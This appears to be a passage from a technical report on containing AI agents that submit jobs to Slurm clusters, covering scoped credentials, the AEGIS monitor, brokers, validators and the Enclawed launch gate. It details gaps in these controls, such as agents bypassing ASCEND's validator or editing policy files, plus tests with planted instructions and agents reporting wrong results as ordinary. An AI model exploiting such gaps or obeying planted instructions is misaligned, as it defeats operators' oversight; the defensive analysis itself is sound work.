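Programs pass the token to Slurm in an environment variable, `SLURM_JWT`, which can reach the job along with the researcher's other variables. One of SchedMD's examples removes the variable at the start of the job, which keeps the token out of the training program and its logs.

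A site can reduce a token's authority by issuing it for `alice_ai` instead of `alice`. The site might also be able to leave some groups out of the token, because Slurm can read a user's groups from the token instead of looking them up. SchedMD doesn't document this feature as a way to restrict users, and some file servers look up groups themselves, so a site would have to test which files the job could open.

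SchedMD recommends setting finer limits through a proxy that authenticates users and applies the site's own rules before requests reach Slurm. *Building the Palmetto API* (2026) describes one such layer, which adds granular permissions to Slurm's web interface. The proxy can hold the powerful scheduler credential so that the agent doesn't have to.

### Scoped access at NERSC and Oak Ridge

Some computing centres already offer web interfaces with narrower credentials. Programs can use NERSC's Superfacility API to submit jobs, move files and check progress. To use most of it, a researcher registers a client, which has its own private key, and chooses a security level. NERSC's *Authentication* describes the two ends of the scale:

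| | Green client | Red client |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Those that would do little damage if someone stole the credential | All, including submitting jobs and running any command |
| Lifetime | 60 days | 2 days, or 30 after a security review |
| Permitted network locations | Many address ranges | Two address ranges |

NERSC also offers an intermediate level with a 30-day lifetime. The program uses its private key to obtain access tokens, which last about ten minutes. A token that appears in a log will probably have expired before anyone finds it. The private key is more valuable because it can be used to obtain new tokens until the client expires.

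The address limit makes a stolen key useless from most of the internet. But if the researcher permits the addresses of NERSC's login nodes, anyone who obtains the key can use it from those nodes. NERSC therefore tells users to make the key file readable only by its owner.

These levels restrict actions well but don't separate one job or dataset from another. Only a red client can submit jobs, and it can also run arbitrary commands, so an agent that launches training needs the broadest level. NERSC also allows clients for collaboration accounts, which several researchers share. A group could use such an account to limit the files a red client can reach, if the account has narrow permissions. According to NERSC's *Superfacility API Documentation*, an agent that only checks whether the systems are running needs no credential.

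Oak Ridge National Laboratory's interface, S3M, checks permissions for both the user and the project. *Enabling Seamless Transitions from Experimental to Production HPC for Interactive Workflows* (2025) describes how users create a token on a web page and include it in their programs' requests. S3M checks each request, carries it out and keeps a log. It also limits the rate of requests, which would help with agents that poll the scheduler in a loop.

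### A job that waits 30 hours and runs for 48

A credential for a batch job may have to stay valid through a long wait in the queue. Suppose a training job waits 30 hours for free GPUs and then runs for 48. If the agent includes a storage key when it submits the job, the key must last 78 hours. Someone who steals the key could use it during the first 30 hours, before the job needs it.

Nobody knows the waiting time in advance, so the agent would have to guess how long the key should last. If it chose 78 hours and the job waited 40, the key would expire ten hours before training finished. A careful user might choose a week, which would give a thief even more time to use the key.

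| | Issued at submission | Issued at start, no renewal | Issued at start, renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of each key | 78 hours | 48 hours | 1 hour |
| Time in the queue with a valid key | 30 hours | None | None |
| Longest use after theft | 78 hours | 48 hours | 1 hour |

*Practical HPCQC Integration with QDMI* (2026) describes a way to supply credentials when a Slurm job starts, used to connect a cluster to quantum computers. Users need an address and credentials to reach each quantum computer. A plugin adds these when Slurm prepares the node, so they don't appear in the user's script. The plugin relies on SPANK, Slurm's system for adding code to job launches, which some centres may not allow. A site could use the same approach for storage keys.

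The one-hour figure is an upper limit. The kubelet normally requests a new token after 80% of the old one's lifetime, or 48 minutes for a one-hour token. A copy stolen right after issue works for 60 minutes, while one stolen just before renewal works for only 12. A copy stolen at a random moment works for 36 minutes on average. These limits apply only to copies taken out of the job. Planted code that stays in the job can read every new token, so it could keep access for the full 48 hours.

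### What renewal needs

Renewal requires a service outside the job that can check whether the job is still running. On Kubernetes, the kubelet does this. If the job instead contained a private key for fetching new tokens, a thief could copy the key and fetch them too. For example, a thief who copied a NERSC red client's private key from a job would have two days of access, even though each token lasts ten minutes.

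The training program also has to load the new token. Other programs can't normally change its environment variables after it starts, so the renewal service should write the token to a file. Kubernetes suggests rereading the file about every five minutes. A program that reads it only at the start will lose access after an hour. If the job saves a checkpoint every two hours, the first save will fail, and a badly written program may then stop and lose two hours of training.

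The official Python library for Kubernetes reloads tokens from version 12.0.0 on, according to KEP-1205. Kubernetes also counts requests that use old tokens. Before turning off the one-year extension, an administrator can use that count to find programs that don't reload their tokens.

The service that issues tokens can also fail. If an outage begins just as a one-hour token is due for renewal, the job has 12 minutes left. With a lifetime of *L*, the remaining time is 0.2*L*, so longer tokens make the job more reliable but give thieves more time:

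| Token lifetime | Longest use after theft | Outage the job can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 10 hours | 10 hours | 2 hours |

A program with a one-hour token can keep training through a longer outage if it saves its checkpoint on the node's own disk and retries the upload. The outage then only delays the upload.

An agent's own credential needs similar planning. If the agent creates a red NERSC client when it submits the job, the client expires 48 hours later, 18 hours into the run. The training continues, but the agent can't use that client to submit the next experiment.

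### Monitoring behaviour during a job

Even a narrow credential can't show whether a job is using its access for the right purpose. Li and colleagues propose AEGIS, a system that checks an agent's behaviour while it runs. They call this behavioural attestation. In computer security, attestation means providing signed evidence about a machine or program so that another system can verify it.

Each agent gets a profile that lists the files it may open, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and how much data it may send. The user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model derive one from the task. AEGIS signs the profile and links it to the agent's Slurm job number, so nobody can substitute a more permissive one.

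A monitor on each node uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel, to record file access, network connections and new programs. Every second, it sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile and checks for data passing between agents, for example when one writes a file that another soon reads. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, remove its file access, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

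Li and colleagues ran four attacks three times each on one 256-core machine, and AEGIS detected all of them. The median delay was about half a second, because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. Before detection, the attacks had sent a median of 50 to 519 bytes, which is too little for a dataset but enough for a 40-character API key. Half a second is fast enough to stop most bulk theft, but the site still has to limit what a stolen key can do.

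Monitoring appears to add little overhead to ordinary work. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor during the attacks. Monitoring slowed opening files by 24% and reading them by 28% in tests that did nothing else, which is close to a worst case. Li and colleagues simulated larger groups and estimated an overhead of about 4% for 500 agents.

In a simulation using four recorded attacks, the simpler defences of network monitoring, file auditing and a strict sandbox each detected two. AEGIS detected all four, but only with an optional component that searches for known malicious text and is off by default. Without that component, AEGIS missed one attack.

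AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of actions would pass the same test about two times in three. Such a monitor would raise about two false alarms an hour at the Harvard agents' median rate of 3.53 commands a minute, if each command counted as one action.

The trials measured how quickly AEGIS detected an attack, but not how quickly Slurm then stopped the job, and an agent can continue sending data until the job stops. Removing file access may not be enough, since a program can normally keep using files it has already opened. Revoking credentials works only if the services that issued them support it, and Slurm's web tokens did not support revocation in 2021.

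AEGIS also depends on an accurate profile. If the profile allows an agent to send 100 MB to its model provider, stolen data sent there within that limit causes no violation. The agent's other jobs have their own job numbers, so each needs a profile too. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the node monitors and the scheduler are trustworthy, and they acknowledge that a central verifier may not suit clusters with thousands of nodes. Tests on a working cluster, with attacks designed by someone else, would be much better evidence than the present trials.

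### A narrow token under a broad UID

A job with a narrow token may still run under the researcher's account. Planted code in that job can ignore the token and open her other projects on the shared file system, or look for an older, broader storage key in her home directory. The narrow token therefore achieves little on the cluster until someone removes the older key or puts it out of reach.

But the UID doesn't control access to object storage, and the storage key doesn't control access to mounted files. Each needs its own limit:

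| Account | With the laboratory's storage key | With a key for one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| `alice` | All her files and all stored data | All her files and one stored dataset, if no broader key is within reach |
| `alice_ai`, with access to two directories | Two directories and all stored data | Two directories and one stored dataset |

Even with a separate account, the agent could delete everything in the laboratory's object storage if its job carried the usual key. A key limited to that job prevents this.

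Narrow keys also help when a key leaks from the cluster, even if the job runs as `alice`. A stranger who finds a storage key in a public code repository can't use Alice's UID, so they can do only what the key allows. The laboratory's key would let them copy or delete all the laboratory's stored data, while run 17's key would let them only read one dataset and add files to one output directory for at most an hour.

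The laboratory should create the separate account first if most of its data are on mounted file systems, and replace the broad key first if most are in object storage. In either case, `alice_ai` should start with an empty home directory, because copying Alice's settings there could also copy her old keys.

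## Checking submissions and supervising running jobs

A submission broker is a program outside the agent's sandbox that submits jobs for the agent. The agent has no scheduler credential, so it sends each request to the broker, which checks the request before passing it to Slurm. The broker can also start the job in a sandbox, which Slurm would not do by itself. Other systems check the agent's commands as it issues them, or supervise a job after it starts. These checks can limit which jobs run and how large they are, but a permitted job can still compute the wrong thing.

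### One job through the chaperon

agent-sandbox's *Chaperon* describes a broker of this kind. The tool runs a coding agent in a sandbox on a Slurm cluster, and the chaperon is the part that submits the agent's jobs. The sandbox hides Slurm's programs, its configuration and the MUNGE service from the agent. An earlier version left MUNGE within reach and relied on substitute Slurm commands, which guarded only against mistakes.

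Suppose the researcher starts the sandbox in `/lab/runs/17` and adds `/lab/data/corpus` as a read-only directory. When the agent submits the fine-tuning job, these steps follow:

1. The agent runs `sbatch`. Inside the sandbox, this is a small substitute program that sends the script, its options and the working directory to the chaperon.
2. The chaperon follows any links in the working directory's path and checks that the real directory lies inside `/lab/runs/17`.
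3. It compares the options with a list of about 40 permitted ones and refuses the request if any other option appears. It also removes forbidden options from the script's opening lines.
4. It places the script inside a second script, which starts the same sandbox on the compute node and runs the job there.
5. It submits the result with the real `sbatch` and passes Slurm's reply back to the agent.

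The forbidden options include those that would run the job as another user or start extra scripts outside the sandbox. A list of permitted options is safer than a list of forbidden ones because the chaperon rejects any new Slurm option until somebody adds it to the permitted list.

A broker is a deputy in Hardy's sense, since it holds the researcher's authority and acts on the agent's requests, so it can repeat the mistake of Tymshare's compiler. Slurm writes whatever a job prints to a file from outside the job's sandbox. If the chaperon passed on any file name the agent chose, Slurm could overwrite a file that the sandbox protects. The chaperon instead has Slurm write to a directory inside the project and leaves a link where the agent asked for the file.

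The chaperon also limits which jobs the agent can control. It tags each job's comment field with the session and project. When the agent asks to cancel a job, the chaperon looks for the tag and refuses if the job came from outside the project. This protects the researcher's other jobs from the agent, even though they run under the same UID. Two agents working on the same project can still cancel each other's jobs unless the researcher chooses a stricter setting that limits each agent to jobs from its current session.

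### What the chaperon leaves open

The agent-sandbox documentation describes the chaperon as a best-effort mechanism that nobody has formally audited. The project's own tests check, among other things, that the chaperon refuses forbidden options and cancels only permitted jobs. They help find faults after an update, but the chaperon's own developers wrote them.

The documentation is also inconsistent about MUNGE. A table comparing sandbox mechanisms in agent-sandbox's *Architecture* lists MUNGE as still available under bubblewrap in one row and as blocked in another. The broker depends on this, so an operator should test it on the cluster first.

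The chaperon is not a firm barrier under Landlock, because Landlock can't hide MUNGE. Some sites may use Landlock without having chosen it. According to agent-sandbox's *Admin-Owned Sandbox Installation*, Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevent bubblewrap from working by default, so agent-sandbox falls back to Landlock unless an administrator permits bubblewrap or installs firejail, another sandbox program.

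The sandbox can also interfere with training because it gives each job a private temporary directory, which breaks the connections that NCCL makes between GPUs. The researcher has to turn this setting off to run the two-GPU fine-tuning job, which then shares the node's temporary directory with other programs.

The chaperon's checks do not cover every risk. The sandbox does not restrict the network, so a job may still be able to send out the dataset. The documentation describes no cap on GPUs, running time or number of jobs, so the site still needs Slurm's own limits.

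The chaperon logs each request's options and working directory but not the text of the script, which might contain keys. By default it deletes logs after seven days, so a researcher who discovers a damaged checkpoint two weeks later may find no record of the request. Even if the log had been kept, it would not show what the script did.

### Who controls the check

A researcher can start an agent without the chaperon, so, like a separate account, it protects the researchers who use it better than it protects a site from those who don't.

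An administrator can install the sandbox's scripts and rules as files that only root can change. Researchers can then add directories for the agent to use, but they can't remove the administrator's list of blocked files. They can still weaken this version of the sandbox, because they choose the sandbox mechanism, how much of the home directory the agent can access and which jobs it can control.

USC CARC checks actions inside the agent's own program. Its harness includes a file of cluster rules that the model reads, a set of fixed permissions, and a script that examines each shell or file action before it happens. The script allows the action, blocks it, or prompts the researcher to decide. It blocks destructive commands aimed at another group's project directory even if Unix permissions would allow them. The researcher must review and approve the batch script before the agent can run `sbatch`.

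The centre tested the script with hundreds of artificial requests, then tested the agents in more than sixty scenarios on the cluster during a maintenance window. It adjusted the rules in response but does not report how many errors it found. It acknowledges that users can install their own copy of an agent, and that a firm boundary would require network and credential controls. Like Purdue's settings for Claude Code, the script does not control what a job does once the agent has submitted it.

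Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California provides a sandbox named Blackhole. It limits the agent to listed directories and, by default, to the network addresses of the laboratory's approved model services. Researchers can add directories themselves but must ask security officers for access to another address. LLNL also advises researchers to run agents inside an existing allocation in most cases. An agent run this way can do much of its testing without submitting a job.

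A Slurm submission plugin runs on the controller and checks every submission, whichever program sent it, so an ordinary account holder can't avoid it. The plugin can refuse a job that asks for too many GPUs or the wrong partition, but, as Metere points out, it receives only the submission, not a record of what the agent did beforehand. Like Slurm's own limits, it can treat the agent more strictly than Alice only if the agent has a separate account.

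| Check | Who sets the rules | Can the account holder bypass it? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's own copy of agent-sandbox | The researcher | Yes | The agent's file access and its jobs |
| Administrator's copy of agent-sandbox | The administrator, except for some settings | Yes | The agent's file access and its jobs |
| USC CARC's harness | The centre | Yes | Shell and file actions in the supported agents |
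| Blackhole | The laboratory | Probably, unless the site blocks other agents | The agent's files and network |
| Slurm submission plugin | The site | No | Every job request, but nothing else the agent does |

A site can use the broker to put the agent's jobs in a sandbox and the plugin to limit any jobs that reach Slurm another way.

### Fixed rules for placement and credit

An agent could also describe the job it needs and leave the choice of machine to ordinary software. *Diamond Agent* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a service that does this for several supercomputers. The agent gives a range for each resource, such as one to four GPUs. A language model may draft the ranges, but fixed rules decide whether and where the job can run. The agent never receives the credentials for the supercomputers.

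The service considers every available combination of system, partition, account and job size. It rejects those that break a rule on matters such as authorization, running time or type of GPU. It also rejects any combination that would cost too much:

predicted charge ≤ credit that the user allows for this task at that site.

The service picks the remaining combination with the lowest estimated total of waiting, running and preparation time. Suppose the fine-tuning job needs 24 GPU-hours and the researcher allows 20 at site A and 40 each at sites B and C. The service excludes A even if its GPUs are idle. If B has a three-hour queue and C a one-hour queue, and the job would otherwise take equally long at both, the service picks C.

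Xie and colleagues tested the placement in 19 rounds with 83 jobs on four supercomputers. In each round, they sent the same job to several places at almost the same time and compared the chosen place with the fastest one.

| Rule | Median time lost | Time lost in the slowest 5% of rounds | Average completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the same system | 42 seconds | At least 5,873 seconds | 1,422 seconds |
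| Shortest queue | 4 seconds | At least 3,000 seconds | 738 seconds |
| Diamond Agent's estimate | 4 seconds | At least 3,000 seconds | 817 seconds |

Diamond Agent did much better than always using the same system, but a rule of choosing the shortest queue lost no more time at the median than the agent and had a lower average completion time. The test jobs did nothing but wait for three or five minutes once they started, so the results mainly measure time spent in queues.

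Two further trials used real coding agents. Each agent submitted a job, became inactive, and resumed when the service reported that the job had finished, after 37 minutes in one trial and 84 in the other. Neither agent checked the job's status while waiting. This arrangement avoids the repeated scheduler queries that agents made at Harvard, although the service still has to monitor the queues.

These results provide little evidence about security. Xie and colleagues report that the service rejected an impossible request for 200 GB of memory per GPU, but they did not test the service against an agent that tried to break the rules. The service also does not sandbox the job's code. Its credit limit would stop an agent from using too many credits, but not from deleting a dataset with a job that stayed within the limit.

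### A validator that agents can go around

*ASCEND* includes a tool named `hpcrun`, which takes a job description with separate fields for the site, GPUs, running time and program. Before submission, a validator checks the fields against site rules and searches the code for prohibited commands. A field that contains a number is easier to check than a shell script that might calculate the same number in many ways.

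The validator rejected 29 of 30 deliberately constructed violations. It held the other for a person to approve because it requested 10 node-hours and the limit for automatic approval was 8. The validator also denied 3 of 14 legitimate requests (21%, 95% confidence interval 8% to 48%). All three contained a comment or document that warned against a prohibited action, and the validator could not distinguish the warning from the action.

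But the validator protects only against mistakes, because it checks only the jobs that an agent sends through `hpcrun`. The agent still has a shell under the researcher's account and can submit with ordinary Slurm commands, as it did for every submission in the paper's four demonstrations. The researcher also owns the policy files, so an agent running as her can normally edit them.

A comparison also found that ASCEND's interface did not benefit agents that were trying to follow the rules. Given the same site documentation, the agents with the interface and the agents without it both prepared ten correct submissions out of ten. An early version of the grading program had given the agents without the interface only six out of ten because it marked down correct shell scripts. The trial used only five different tasks, so it could have missed a real difference.

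### Enclawed's launch gate and leases

In October 2026, Metere, who works for the company that makes Enclawed, described a system that checks job launches and then supervises the running job. Its launch gate examines each shell command before the agent can run it. It looks for commands that start jobs, including any inside a batch script, and compares them with a policy. The policy can limit the programs, number of processes, nodes, running time, partitions and the agent's total node-hours.

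The gate refuses any command it can't interpret completely, such as one whose number of processes depends on a variable it can't resolve. This will block some legitimate scripts, so a site can first run the gate in a mode that records its decisions without enforcing them. Metere chose fixed rules over a second language model because planted text might manipulate that model too, and because an auditor can later reproduce a decision made by fixed rules.

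Once the job starts, each of its processes has a supervisor, a small program that reports to a group of coordinators about once a second. The coordinators grant the process a lease, which is permission to continue for a short time, such as ten seconds. If the lease runs out, the supervisor pauses the process until the coordinators grant a new one, and the process then resumes where it stopped. The supervisor kills the process if the node's security device reports tampering. That device, which the company also makes, holds the key that signs the node's reports.

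No single coordinator can grant a lease. With *n* coordinators, the number that must agree is

*n* − ⌊(*n* − 1)/3⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Four coordinators need three to agree, so the job survives the loss of one. In a test, Metere stopped two of four. All 16 processes of a simulation paused about three seconds later. They resumed 1.3 seconds after he restarted the coordinators, and the simulation finished normally.

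Slurm can already cancel a running job, but only if someone sends the command. With leases, a job pauses when it loses contact with the coordinators. However, a lease doesn't show that the job is behaving properly, and a job that follows planted instructions on a healthy node would keep receiving leases. AEGIS, the attestation system, compares a job's behaviour with what its profile allows.

Supervision had no measurable effect on the simulation's main computation but added a total of about three seconds at the start and end of each job. That is less than 0.1% of an hour-long job and about 1.6% of the Harvard agents' median job of 193 seconds. A third of those agents' jobs finished within a minute, and for these it would be at least 5%.

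By default, Enclawed runs its supervisors under the job's own account, so it needs no administrator rights. Metere acknowledges that the same account can stop the supervisors. A site can run them under a separate account, but this requires administrator rights.

### 24 refusals and 108 permissions

Metere tested the gate with 16 agents that used an 8-billion-parameter language model. Each had to simulate a fluid at a particular temperature and report the pressure. Four also received planted instructions to start a 64-process job and to submit a job that archived the home directory. Over five runs, the agents tried 24 times to follow these instructions, and the gate blocked every attempt. It allowed all 108 legitimate launches.

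The gate may have a failure rate above zero even though it had no failures in 24 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a gate that wrongly allowed 12% of harmful launches would still refuse all 24 about 5% of the time, because (1 − 0.12)²⁴ ≈ 0.05. The same calculation for the 108 legitimate launches shows that the rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 2.7%.

The real uncertainty is larger because the attempts were not independent. They all came from the same two planted orders. The gate always gives the same answer to the same command under the same policy, so repeating a command gives no evidence about how the gate would treat a different one. A better test would use many different harmful commands, including some from people trying to defeat the gate.

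The trial's policy was also unusually strict. It allowed one simulation program, running as a single process, and no Slurm jobs, so the gate could refuse the archiving job just because it used Slurm. On a Slurm cluster, the policy would have to permit `sbatch`, and the gate would have to separate good submissions from bad ones. The trial did not measure how well the gate does that, or how often it would refuse the varied scripts researchers normally use.

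The trial ran on one machine, which also hosted all four coordinators. Metere's other attacks on the system followed fixed scripts, and he says the next step is to test it across many nodes. The gate's code and the test scripts are public, so others could run broader tests without relying on the company.

Metere notes that a permitted job can still produce a wrong result. In one run, the gate made the right decision on every launch, but only 5 of the 16 agents reported a pressure within 1% of the value in their own output. Some reported a sum instead of an average, and others reported nothing. In an earlier run with less precise instructions, 12 agents simulated the default temperature instead of the one they had been assigned, and none gave a correct answer. The wrong answers looked like ordinary results, and Metere found them only by recalculating the pressures from the simulation output.

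For important results, he recommends that the site fix the inputs itself, run the job under an account the agent can't use, recalculate the result from the program's output, and verify it independently. The separate account matters because an agent with the job's UID can rewrite a file while the job is reading it.

### Approval by a person

According to Metere, at least one university centre forbids agents from submitting or controlling jobs unless a person approves each action. A person can notice problems that a fixed rule would miss, such as a pointless experiment or the wrong dataset. How much work these approvals take depends on how the agent runs its experiments.

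The Harvard agents took a median of 16.3 minutes to inspect a job, edit something and resubmit. An agent that kept up this pace for 24 hours would submit about 88 jobs. A researcher who spent two minutes checking each script would need almost three hours a day for one agent. Zheng and colleagues also found that agents kept working through nights and weekends. A job that needs approval at seven in the evening might wait until nine the next morning, and the agent could have completed about 50 rounds in that time.

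Approving jobs is much easier when an agent submits them less often. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent submitted roughly 150 jobs in ten weeks, which would take about five hours to review at two minutes each. They report that waiting in the queue was often the longest part of an experiment, so a short review would have delayed the work only slightly.

A person who approves dozens of nearly identical scripts will probably read them less carefully over time. If a batch script starts `train.py`, the agent can also change that program without changing the script, so the researcher would have to review both. Some interfaces have no prompts for approving individual commands. On ASCEND's web page, for example, the researcher approves everything in advance.

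### Budgets for routine jobs

A budget lets the researcher approve an amount of computing once and leave the agent to divide it among jobs. Suppose she allows 100 GPU-hours and requires approval for any job above 8. The agent runs 60 tests on one GPU, each lasting 193 seconds, which use about 3.2 GPU-hours in total. It then asks for approval to run the full fine-tuning job, which uses 24. The researcher reviews one request instead of 61, and about 73 GPU-hours remain afterward.

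An agent's total compute use matters as well as the size of each job. ASCEND checks its 8 node-hour threshold separately for every request and has not implemented a cumulative budget. Ten requests for 7 node-hours each would therefore pass without approval, although they total 70 node-hours. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar problem with giving short test jobs priority, since an agent could split a long run into short jobs that resume from checkpoints. A cumulative budget limits total compute use in both cases, but the site also needs to limit how often the agent submits jobs.

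Enclawed charges a job to the budget when the gate admits it. If a site does the same and does not return unused time, four fine-tuning jobs that crash in their first minute would use up 96 of the 100 GPU-hours. Charging only for actual use avoids this, but the system must then reserve enough of the budget for running jobs, or together they could exceed it.

The site should keep the budget where the agent can't change it, as Slurm does with its own limits. Even then, the budget only limits how much computing the agent uses. A job that deletes the project's checkpoints may need only one processor for two minutes, so researchers should also require approval for any job, however small, that requests unusual access, such as permission to write outside its output directory.
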